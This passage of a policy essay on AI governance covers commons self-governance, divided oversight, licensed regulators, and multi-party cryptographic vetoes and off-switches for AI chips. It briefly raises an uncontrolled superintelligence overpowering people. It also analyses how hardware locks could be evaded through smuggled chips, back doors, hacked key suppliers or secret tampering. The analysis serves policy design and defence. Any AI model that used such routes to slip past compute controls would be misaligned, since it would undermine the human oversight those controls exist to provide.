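| Users help to make the rules | Farmers meet every two or three years and elect their officials |
| Monitors answer to the users | Each canal's elected head, the syndic, must farm land on that canal |
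| Penalties that start small | Fines vary with the gravity of the offence |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A water court meets every Thursday, without lawyers |
| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Local control has survived many changes of national government |
| Layers, where the system is large | Each canal runs itself, and the syndics of seven canals plan for shortages together |

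Farmers on two of the canals wrote down their rules in 1435, and many of the customs were older. In ordinary low water, farmers along a side canal irrigate in a fixed order. Each may take as much as the crops need, but anyone who isn't ready when the water arrives must wait for the next round. The next farmer in line therefore has good reason to stand nearby and watch the one ahead.

Records of fines survive from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system. Ostrom estimated that its roughly 1,000 irrigators had 25,000 chances to steal water in a year and were recorded doing so about 200 times, a rate of 0.8 percent. Even if guards missed three thefts in four, the rate would be only about 3 percent. Most fines were no more than a few pennies. Small fines can deter theft when detection is likely and the gain from one stolen turn is modest. Elsewhere, too, Ostrom and her colleagues never found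 users relying on the rule from the repeated game in which a single breach ends cooperation for ever.

Elinor Ostrom rated the coastal fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, as fragile. Each September the fishers drew lots for named fishing spots, and then every boat moved one spot along each day. A cheat who took a good spot would meet the fisher whose turn it was. But nothing limited the number of fishers. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* adds that the agreement was not legally binding and that only about half the fishers belonged to the cooperative behind it. In 1985 there were 40 boats for 37 spots, so the system could still cope by having a few fishers draw blanks and wait. A rush of newcomers could have broken it, even if the members watched one another closely.

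### Covenants with and without a sword

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this in the laboratory. Groups of eight students each received 10 or 25 tokens per round, and could put them in a safe investment that paid 5 per token or in a common pool. If the group put in *X* tokens, the pool paid 23*X* − 0.25*X*², which the investors shared in proportion to their stakes. The gain over the safe investment was therefore

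18*X* − 0.25*X*².

The group's gain is highest, at 324, when it invests 36 tokens. But a selfish player keeps adding tokens until the last one earns only 5, which happens when all eight players invest 8 each. The group then invests 64 tokens and gains 128, just under 40 percent of the maximum. It loses money if it invests more than 72.

The researchers then let some groups talk, let others pay a fee to fine a player, and let others do both. Nobody enforced what the players promised. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives the average efficiency, meaning the share of the maximum gain, for players with 25 tokens:

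| What players could do | Efficiency | Efficiency after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Talking alone raised the yield a great deal. Fines without talking barely raised it and wasted money, partly because players seem to have fined others in revenge. The groups in the last row broke only 4 percent of their agreements, but they had chosen to adopt fines, so they may have been more cooperative from the start. A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that fines between players did not raise the yield, with or without talking. The benefit of talking is therefore the more reliable result.

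Players also cooperated less when cheating was more tempting. Those who talked before every round reached 99 percent of the maximum net return from the shared resource when each had 10 tokens, but 73 percent when each had 25, because each could do more damage by cheating. Ostrom compares the two cases to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws and with chainsaws. AI developers are getting more powerful tools every year, so the 25-token result is probably the better guide for AI.

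### How far developers resemble irrigators

Valencia's farmers know who is entitled to water, and it is currently almost as clear whom AI oversight would need to cover. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimated that oversight of frontier training could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each controlled nuclear good. Belfield notes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken this argument. Open-weight models also weaken it, since they let outsiders start close to the frontier.

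AI developers' conduct is harder to see than irrigators' conduct, because rivals cannot watch a training run as a farmer watches water enter a neighbour's field. Developers also deal with one another repeatedly, but a farmer who stole water in Valencia gained only one turn, and the water came round again about a fortnight later. If a few months of hidden racing could give a developer a permanent lead, a penalty that starts at a few pennies would be useless, and there might be no second offence to punish.

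Two of Ostrom's other principles also fit AI badly. Antitrust law limits American developers' right to make their own rules, a right Valencia's irrigators had for centuries. Farmers who took too much water mainly harmed other farmers, who had a vote. A reckless developer would endanger billions of people who have no say in the developers' agreements, so six companies could govern themselves very well and still serve only their own interests.

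Ostrom did not claim that her findings would apply to a case like frontier AI. The largest group she studied had about 15,000 users, all in one country. She thought that models predicting the ruin of shared resources worked well when people act independently, cannot communicate and have little trust, as with the whaling fleets that wiped out most of the Antarctic's blue whales. Frontier developers are few and talk to each other constantly, which puts them somewhere between the irrigators she studied and the whalers.

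### Total effort and the weakest participant

Some problems would not suit many centres even under perfect conditions for cooperation. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round island where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall along their own plot. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so one owner who builds too low can flood everybody. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes global problems of this kind from those that depend on total effort. Eradicating smallpox depended on the last country to have the disease, but with greenhouse gases every tonne cut helps, no matter who cuts it.

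Polycentric oversight suits public goods that depend on total effort, because a failure in one place loses only that place's contribution. It may fail for goods that depend on the weakest participant. How developers respond can determine which kind of problem a risk presents. Suppose ten countries each have an independent 2 percent chance a year of causing an AI disaster that would harm the whole world. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If nine countries cut their chance to 0.1 percent and the tenth does nothing, the total falls to about 3 percent, so most of the benefit remains. If developers in the nine countries instead move their dangerous work to the tenth, the total returns to about 18 percent, and safety now depends on the weakest participant.

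Biased hiring software, fraud and unsafe medical tools mostly belong to the first kind, since a strict regulator protects its own residents even if its neighbours are lax. Guarding a dangerous model against theft belongs to the second, because thieves need to steal only the worst-protected copy. Preventing the open release of a model with dangerous biological capabilities also belongs to the second, since nobody can recall a file once others have copied it.

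People disagree about whether defences would work against the largest AI risks. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could overpower everyone, prevention depends on the least careful developer. If many other AI systems of similar strength could contain it, each country's defences would help, and total effort would matter more. The same disagreement applies to pandemics, because better vaccines and air filtration could limit an attack made possible by a model with lax safeguards. A government's view of how many regulators the world can safely have therefore depends partly on whether it expects defence to work.

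Hirshleifer showed that free riding is a smaller problem for goods that depend on the weakest participant, since an owner who lowers their part of a shared sea wall floods their own land too. The usual obstacle is that a participant can't afford to contribute or doesn't believe in the danger. Others can help when the problem is money. Foreign donors paid about a third of the cost of eradicating smallpox, and the World Health Organization coordinated the work without the power to force any country to take part. Frontier countries could likewise pay for security and testing in a country with a weak regulator, but they would have much less to offer a government that doesn't believe the danger is real.

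### Divided oversight in practice

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight between national authorities and the European Commission. National authorities police most uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. If one authority restricts a product, the others have three months to object, and the Commission settles any dispute. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, which avoids 27 separate national rulings on a model that can be used in every member state. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

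This is federated oversight with a central authority for one part. The Commission can also change the amount of training compute above which the strictest duties apply, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In November 2025 the Commission proposed putting the AI Office in charge of many products built on general-purpose models as well, to reduce fragmentation.

In the United States, the states acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The order's supporters object to the cost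 of following fifty sets of rules. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) describes the order as part of an effort to shield the industry from regulation.

Both could be true, and a federal law could address the first concern by setting either a floor or a ceiling. A floor would let states go further, as in a federated system. A ceiling would remove the other centres of oversight, so a federal mistake would apply in every state.

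The main international body is a network of government AI institutes that develop tests for advanced models. Belfield's 2024 list of members had ten countries and the EU's AI Office, but not China. The institutes have run joint tests, and some, including the American one, test models for their own governments. The network can't compel developers or members to do anything, so it is far from a central authority, but it also can't stop an AI race. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving the institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis under conditions agreed in advance. Each institute would remain a national body, though several might act at once.

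### Equivalent effect

Regulators can cooperate without adopting the same text if their rules have the same effect, which Aleksei Turobov calls functional equivalence. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and finds that these bodies largely agree on what oversight should achieve but disagree about methods. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC emphasises human officials who authorise decisions, while the South-East Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov argues that all such approaches let people examine, contest and correct decisions, so no single authority has to impose uniform rules.

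An official's approval does little for someone refused a loan who never learns that a machine was involved. Policy documents also record what governments intend, which may differ from what they do. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that most current efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to constrain frontier capabilities. Agreement on these easier subjects is weak evidence that governments could agree to slow AI development.

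Equivalence is more useful where the outcome is measurable. If two countries limit training runs to 10²⁷ operations, one could require permits and the other could audit data centres afterwards. Each would only need evidence that no run in the other's territory had passed the limit. California's SB 53 includes a modest version of this idea by letting the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

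Somebody still has to judge whether rules are equivalent. European law generally lets companies send personal data to a country if the Commission finds its protection adequate. The Commission approved two successive arrangements with the United States, and the EU's highest court struck down both, in 2015 and 2020, because American protection was not "essentially equivalent". The United States had no vote in either decision. Two AI powers would probably insist on judging each other's rules, or on a joint panel.

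### Licensed private regulators

Governments could also create several centres of oversight deliberately, as Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The government would audit the regulators and could revoke their licences. Competition should reward whoever finds the cheapest effective method, and private firms can hire experts whom a ministry can't afford.

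Competition could just as easily reward the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies, whose customers chose and paid them, gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The scheme therefore depends on the government's audits of the regulators. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled payments to regulators in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They found that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies learn to behave just well enough and regulators then stop improving their methods. They recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that one missed something it should have caught.

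The harder problem is measuring the outcome. A government can count car crashes or wrongly refused loans, but nobody can measure a rate of AI takeovers and then adjust. For such risks, the regulators would have to aim at a substitute, such as passing a test for dangerous capabilities, and would compete over how cheaply their clients could pass it.

### Moving to the weakest regulator

A developer that dislikes one centre's rules can move to another. This can happen even when every centre applies the same law, as in European data protection. A company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator where it has its main office, and many technology firms chose Ireland. When the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, other regulators objected, and their joint board required a reassessment that raised the fine to €225 million. Regulators can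 therefore correct a weak peer, but the case took almost three years, which would be too slow to stop a forbidden training run that takes a few months or less.

A large market can also apply its rules to anyone who sells there. The AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever their developers trained them, so a company that wants European customers could not avoid the rules by moving to a laxer country. Moving would still help a company that kept its strongest model for internal research, and much of the danger of a race lies in that kind of use.

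Belfield's proposal addresses this gap by restricting chip imports. National regulators would keep their own regimes, an international agency would certify that each met common standards, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. A country with a weak regulator would then lose access to the hardware that attracts developers. This would be the strongest protection against relocation, but power would be far from dispersed, because the agency would judge every country, and any that failed certification or left would lose its chip supply. Whether the agency could widen its own remit, the fourth test, would depend on who could rewrite the certification standards.

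### One centre or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), studied older regimes in fields such as trade and the environment to weigh the pros and cons of a central body. A single body can have more political weight, avoid duplicated work, and make it easier for poor countries to take part, since they only need to send one delegation. It also prevents forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever body favours them. In the 1980s, for instance, rich countries moved talks on patents and copyright from a UN agency to trade negotiations, where they had more leverage.

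However, a central body is slow to create and hard to reform, and if it is captured or becomes outdated, no other institution is there to do its job. It also faces the same tradeoff as the treaties Barrett studied, between having many members and having demanding rules. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but locking in a bad one could be worse. They suggest watching whether the existing bodies begin to coordinate on their own.

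The advice to wait seems sound for risks that depend on everyone's combined effort, where a slow or mistaken regulator does limited harm. When a risk depends on the weakest participant, waiting is dangerous, though a bad central body would also do the most damage in that case.

A polycentric system can also become centralised without anyone founding a central authority, if companies everywhere start following one jurisdiction's rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the EU. It happens when a market is too valuable to leave and a separate product for it would be expensive to make, so companies follow that market's rules everywhere. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so rules about training could spread worldwide. Rules about particular features spread less, because companies can switch those features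 off in one region or stay out of it, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a model that handled images from the EU.

People in Nairobi or Jakarta might welcome the protection of EU rules, but they have no vote in Brussels and no way to appeal. If a rule is wrong, the mistake applies everywhere, and no other region is trying an alternative. A second large market with different rules would restore some choice if companies could comply with both. A company that couldn't would have to pick one set of rules, and smaller countries would get whichever it picked.

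## Multi-party vetoes over frontier compute

If one large market sets everybody's rules, people elsewhere have no vote on them. A multi-party veto addresses this by requiring several independent parties to consent to an action. With a veto over compute, advanced AI chips would run only while several governments or organisations agreed to it. Nobody would have to catch or fine a developer that ignored a pause, because its chips would stop.

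People use the word "veto" for two arrangements with opposite effects. Suppose three parties hold signing keys for a set of chips. If the chips need all three signatures to keep running, any one party can stop them. If one signature is enough, the chips stop only when all three parties refuse, so any one party can keep them running. Both are cases of k-of-n approval, in which at least k of n key-holders must consent. Stopping the chips takes n − k + 1 refusals, or two if two of three parties must sign.

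The effect of a veto also depends on what the parties are signing. When a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution, things go on as before, but a veto over running chips stops the chips.

### How a chip counts signatures

A digital signature uses two matching numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, such as "run until 12 March". Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but nobody can forge one without the private key, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. To require two of three signatures, a manufacturer can store three public keys in each chip, with a program that lets the chip run only if it finds valid signatures for at least two of them.

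Another method splits one private key among several holders. Suppose the key is 7, and a straight line starts at height 7 and rises by 2 with each step to the right. Its height is 9 after one step, 11 after two and 13 after three. Each holder gets one of these points. Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so a single point reveals nothing about the key, but any two points determine the line and therefore the key. Modern versions let the holders sign together without ever assembling the key in one place.

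The signed message works as a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computation. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design in which a chip checks for a valid, unused licence when it starts up. A meter then counts down as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence.

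The chips have to stop when a signature fails to arrive, because a message ordering them to stop would be easy to block. The owner controls what information reaches the chip, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The drawback of this design is that a broken server or a dispute among the key-holders can halt the chips just as a deliberate refusal would.

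### One signature for every chip

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a shared off-switch for AI hardware. He would rely on legal liability first, and would turn to hardware only if convinced that something stronger was necessary. Industrial AI machines, but not consumer devices, would contain a trusted chip that let the hardware keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

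Each signature would authorize every chip to run for the week, without naming any particular one, so anyone who had it could use it on any machine. The bodies could also be required to publish each signature on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can quietly alter, and the chips would require proof of publication. Three bodies that secretly wanted to let one army continue during a pause would then have to let everyone continue.

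Requiring the bodies to stop all chips or none is meant to prevent selective punishment. If they could refuse one country's chips, they might do so over a trade dispute, since it would do little harm to their own governments. An all-or-nothing rule would make them stop their friends and sponsors too. Buterin also thinks a technical shutdown would be harder to weaken than a legal one, because governments tend to exempt their own militaries from laws. Inspectors could check at random for hardware that had escaped the controls.

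*Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to throttle or shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. A single department could act quickly against a dangerous model, but it could also use this power against a disfavoured company, and nobody outside the United States would have a say.

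The blunt design can't single out a cheat, so the only response to one government's secret training run is to stop everybody's work, and a run on chips without the lock would continue anyway. Smuggled chips would also receive the weekly signature. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a government that claims to have lost some chips but is using them in a hidden data centre. An obvious remedy would be to refuse licences to those chips, but device-independent signatures rule this out.

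Buterin admits that the pause button has "holes" and calls it a temporary stopgap. He expects that whatever is possible on a supercomputer today will be possible on a laptop in about five years. Better algorithms could undo the effect of a pause sooner. A 90 percent cut leaves a tenth of the compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for the years before 2024, a tenth is enough to do the same work after about 27 months. With a halving time of four months, it takes 13 months. The effect would probably last longer than these figures, because experiments also need chips and research would slow during a pause. Still, the figures fit Buterin's one or two years fairly well, so a pause is probably worth little unless people use it to build defences.

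### The odds of a wrong decision

A shared veto can fail in two ways. It can stop the chips when there is no danger, or it can let them run when there is. Suppose each of three bodies has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing to sign when nothing is the matter. In a real emergency, each has a 20 percent chance of giving in to pressure and signing anyway. If the bodies act independently, the chances are:

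| Signatures needed to run | Wrongful stop | Blocked pause |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 − 0.95³ = 14% | 0.2³ = 0.8% |
| Two of three | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% | 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10% |
| One of three | 0.05³ = 0.01% | 1 − 0.8³ = 49% |

Requiring all three signatures gives the most protection against a blocked pause but the least against a false alarm. Which rule is better depends on how common emergencies are and how much harm each mistake does. If one decision in 20 comes during a real emergency, the stricter rule is better only if a blocked pause is at least 27 times as bad as a wrongful stop. People who fear extinction will think it is far worse than that, but people who expect most alarms to be false, or who run a hospital on cloud software, may not.

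The bodies in Buterin's proposal would decide every week, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem. If each body had a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing each week, the three-signature rule would wrongly stop the world's AI chips about once every seven weeks. To keep the chance of a wrongful stop at 14 percent a year, each body could wrongly refuse only about once in 20 years. That would be hard for a committee whose members may disagree about what counts as danger.

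Weekly signing also affects how well a pause holds. Suppose each of the three bodies has a 20 percent chance of giving in to pressure in any week, independent of the other bodies and of earlier weeks. The chips would then run for an average of 0.4 weeks in a year-long pause if all three had to sign, and for 5.4 weeks if two were enough. In practice, a government that successfully pressured a body one week would probably succeed again the next.

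### Shared patrons and hacked suppliers

These odds depend heavily on independence. Suppose one government pays most of the budget of two of the three bodies, and they always do as it wishes. They then act as a single body:

| Signatures needed to run | Wrongful stop | Blocked pause |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10% | 4% |
| Two of three | 5% | 20% |

If a patron controls two of the three bodies and two signatures are enough to block a pause, the third body has no say. The chance of a blocked pause then doubles to 20 percent, the same as with a single body. If all three must sign, the chance rises fivefold but stays low, because the third body can still refuse. If the patron controls all three, the chance is 20 percent under either rule.

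A technical weakness can have the same effect without any corruption. Three bodies with nothing else in common might buy the devices that guard their private keys from one supplier. If there is a 3 percent chance that a hacker gets into those devices and signs for everybody, the chance of a blocked pause under the three-signature rule rises from 0.8 to 3.8 percent. Adding more bodies would not bring it below 3 percent if they all bought from the same supplier. The hacker could also delete the keys, which would stop the chips until engineers replaced the keys inside every chip.

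The chips are another point of failure, because a back door in the lock could let someone use them without the required signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each design and build a security processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one would be useless unless the other had a matching one, so countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. The second processor might raise the cost of the security parts from about 5 percent of the chip's cost to about 10 percent.

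Testing a random sample would also catch large frauds. If inspectors took apart one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one bad device if there were 1,000 of them, and more than a 99.99 percent chance if there were 10,000, which is closer to what a secret training run would need. But a thief who wants to copy a finished model may need only one compromised device, and sampling would almost certainly miss it.

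### What engineers have built

Petrie and colleagues describe the most ambitious version of the hardware, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work, and co-author David Dalrymple came up with the original concept. A small "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could inspect and encrypt everything going in or out. A sealed enclosure would surround the chip and the processor. If anyone broke in, sensors would wipe the secret keys, and could also ruin the chip by blowing tiny fuses. This self-destruct system would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

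The guarantee processor could prove facts to outsiders, such as how much computation a training run used. It could also refuse to train a model beyond a set size, or require licences signed by one, most or all of a group of governments. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years to develop.

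Ansari (2026), a computer engineer, reviewed the whole field in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and reached a sober conclusion about vetoes:

| Component | State of readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Built-in keys, checks on firmware and proof of identity in Nvidia's H100 | Already in commercial chips |
| Licences that build on those features | Near-term engineering |
| Off-switches and metering that could resist a hostile state | Research needed |
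| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative, with no prototype |

The features in the H100 were designed to protect cloud customers' data, and its operation counters were designed for debugging. Both would be useful if the chip's owner cooperates, but they are much weaker against an owner who wants to cheat. Designers of a joint approval system also have to decide who chooses the key-holders, how to store the keys, and what happens when a key-holder does not respond.

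*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each able to stop part of the chip's essential circuitry when its licence expires. An attacker would have to disable the blocks one by one. The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

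Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. Work that began now would give wide coverage between 2032 and the end of 2034. Chips that companies already own add a second delay. If the world's computing power doubles every year and every new chip has a lock, the unlocked chips will make up 10 percent of the total after 3.3 years and 1 percent after 6.6 years. Until then, a refusal to sign could not produce the cuts Buterin has in mind.

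The "Compute Pause Button" proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to fill such gaps with ordinary regulation. The proposal combines hardware limits with chip registers, buyer identity checks, export controls and production quotas. The button would block training runs above a compute ceiling, whereas Buterin's would stop the chips altogether. Ordinary services could therefore continue during a pause, but someone would have to keep lowering the ceiling as algorithms improved. The paper suggests that an expert panel meet regularly and that regulators have the power to act quickly on its advice. A regulator that could quickly change the limit worldwide comes close to meeting the fourth test of a central authority. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will, the institutions and the technology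 may not be ready.

Chipmakers may be more flexible in private than in public. US Representative Bill Foster said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him the company could build the tracking features that a pending bill would require (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tracking a chip is much easier than switching it off, but both depend on a secret key that the owner can't extract.

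### A foreign switch in every chip

In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia denied that its chips had such a back door, and in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* it argued that they should not have kill switches either, since they run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and cars.

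Buterin's exemption for consumer hardware would answer part of this, but not the regulators' main worry. Suppose the United States and China each held one of three keys. If all three signatures were necessary, Washington could still stop China's chips by withholding its own signature. American chips would stop too under the all-or-nothing rule, but a government that feared losing the race might accept that. If any one signature were enough, each country could always keep its own chips running. Great powers would find this rule easiest to accept, but nobody could then pause their work without their consent.

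Aarne and Petrie look for a compromise by limiting what the veto covers. When a licence expired, the chips could keep a permanent set of basic rights, so that small clusters could still do any calculation and large ones could still run models the parties had already approved. A veto would then stop research and large training runs but not hospital software. This would also make a two-of-three rule easier to accept, because a country that lost a vote could still use its chips under the basic rights. But a mistake in those rights would be hard to correct later, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions of the technology could include such rights. They also doubt that major states would accept a vote that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

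Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every major state or bloc to sign each new set of rules, which would expire after perhaps three months. This protects each state from a hostile majority, but it also means the rules can be no stricter than the most reckless member will accept. If members can't agree on new rules before the old ones expire, the chips lock.

Aarne and Petrie therefore let members extend the old rules with fewer signatures. If one signature is enough, a member could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centres. If a majority of three members must sign, any two can refuse to extend the rules until the third gives them what they want.

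### One project with many owners

A veto over the world's chips requires locks on nearly all of them. If frontier training took place in a single jointly owned project, the owners would need locks on only that project's chips.

Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. It would begin with a pilot, grow, absorb the remaining projects, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or one state. In 2024, Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and as much power as a city of a million people, so cost is another reason to share. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would go further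 by developing advanced AI and having its members ban everyone else in the world from doing so.

Researchers at Forethought have suggested Intelsat as a model for such a project. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran communications satellites. It began in 1964, when the United States had the leading satellite technology and its allies wanted a share. Votes were based on investment. The American company Comsat started with 61 percent, Western European members with 30.5 percent, and Canada, Japan and Australia with 8.5 percent between them.

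Important decisions needed at least 73.5 points, which was 12.5 more than Comsat, the largest member, held. The other members had only 39 points between them, so none could pass without Comsat. The Europeans could also block a decision by voting together, because Comsat and the other three members had only 69.5 points.

Permanent rules replaced these in 1973. Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it used the satellites, up to a limit of 40 percent. A major decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. A large member could usually block a decision, but not when nearly all the others supported it. This rule would suit an AI project because it gives the main contributors a reason to join without giving any one of them a permanent veto.

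Intelsat is a less encouraging example in two other ways. The Soviet Union stayed outside and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite systems could coexist without much danger, but a rival AI project would restart the race. Intelsat's voting rules also did not cover the American rockets that launched satellites. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their own satellite, Symphonie, in the 1970s, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. Europe responded by developing the Ariane rocket.

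An AI project would give even more power to whoever controlled the physical equipment. A government that seized a telephone satellite would gain little, but one that seized a frontier model, its chips and the staff who understand them might gain a decisive advantage, whatever the charter said about votes. Locks that disable the chips unless the parties keep signing would help only if they took effect before that government could finish a training run. Suppose the project has a million chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and has done 90 percent of a training run of 10²⁷ operations. The host country could finish the rest in just under three days. If it took over the day after the weekly signatures arrived, the chips would keep running for six more days.

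Daily signatures would close that gap but create seven times as many chances for a wrongful stop. The partners could also put the chips, the keys and the engineers in different countries, though training is slower across long distances. Petrie and colleagues also suggest letting each partner run the finished model on sealed chips in its own territory. The partner could use the model but not copy or alter it, and the project could not take it back. After a coup at the main site, the other partners could still use the model, although they could not train a successor.

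A jointly owned project is the hard case for dispersed power because its owners can check one another, but the ability to build the strongest AI sits in one place. A project that absorbed all the others would remove the independent rivals who might notice its mistakes. If it alone had permission to train frontier models, it would decide for everyone and could call on its members to compel the rest. Nonmember countries would have no veto, and members could leave only by giving up frontier AI. Such a project would meet at least three of the four tests, and whether it met the fourth would depend on its charter. Belfield's version meets more of the tests as it absorbs competing projects.

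### Who gains if the veto fails

A veto that fails can shift the balance of power among the parties. If the key-holders always sign, out of habit or under pressure, the leading developer gains most, because its rivals have been relying on a veto that no one uses. If the chips stop by mistake, whoever still has unlocked chips gains. Suppose a country has 2 percent of the world's AI computing power, all of it on old chips without locks, and a refusal to sign stops 95 percent of the world's total. That country now has 40 percent of the computing power still running.

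In the worst case, a state secretly finds a way around its own locks. It could keep training during a pause and, where the design required its signature, refuse to sign and keep everyone else's chips off. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make binding rules unacceptable to major states, so they expect an agreement that only verifies compliance to be more stable. If one side breaks such an agreement, the other can resume training at once, whereas a state with locked chips must first work out how to unlock them.

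They argue that binding locks would be better only if a short violation could win the race before anyone responded, perhaps within hours, which they thought implausible in April 2025. But how short the violation must be depends on how long governments take to respond. If they need two months, a violation that takes five weeks could also succeed before they act, and faster algorithms could soon shorten a large training run to five weeks. Locks are therefore most useful when governments are slow and the locks are very hard to break.

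Aarne and Petrie also estimate when a bloc would gain by defecting. They assume that two blocs value winning at 1.5 times the present balance of power and that the first to defect has up to a 75 percent chance of winning. They calculate that a perceived 10 percent risk of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both in the agreement. If the present balance counts as 1 and both defeat and catastrophe count as 0, defecting has an expected value of 0.75 × 1.5 × 0.9, or about 1.01, almost the same as staying. A bloc that fears catastrophe more than defeat would stay. If a broken lock raised the defector's chance of winning to 95 percent, the expected value would rise to 1.28, and the bloc would leave.

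A state that wanted to quit openly could go back to making chips without locks. That would take time, since no country can yet make frontier chips by itself, and the others could see new factories and respond. An outsider that could not make its own chips would have to buy locked ones or go without. Secret tampering is therefore the most important kind of defection, and nobody can rule it out by reasoning about the design. Aarne and Petrie propose giving security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, which would show how hard the locks are to break before any government had to rely on them.

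## Mission creep: how coordination bodies become central authorities

Mission creep is the growth of a body's powers beyond the task its founders gave it. Journalists began using the phrase in 1993, when American and UN troops sent to Somalia to protect food deliveries ended up hunting a warlord. Mission creep matters most for the fourth test of a central authority, the ability to expand its own mandate. For example, a body that holds a set of chip keys might meet none of the four tests on its first day and several of them ten years later.

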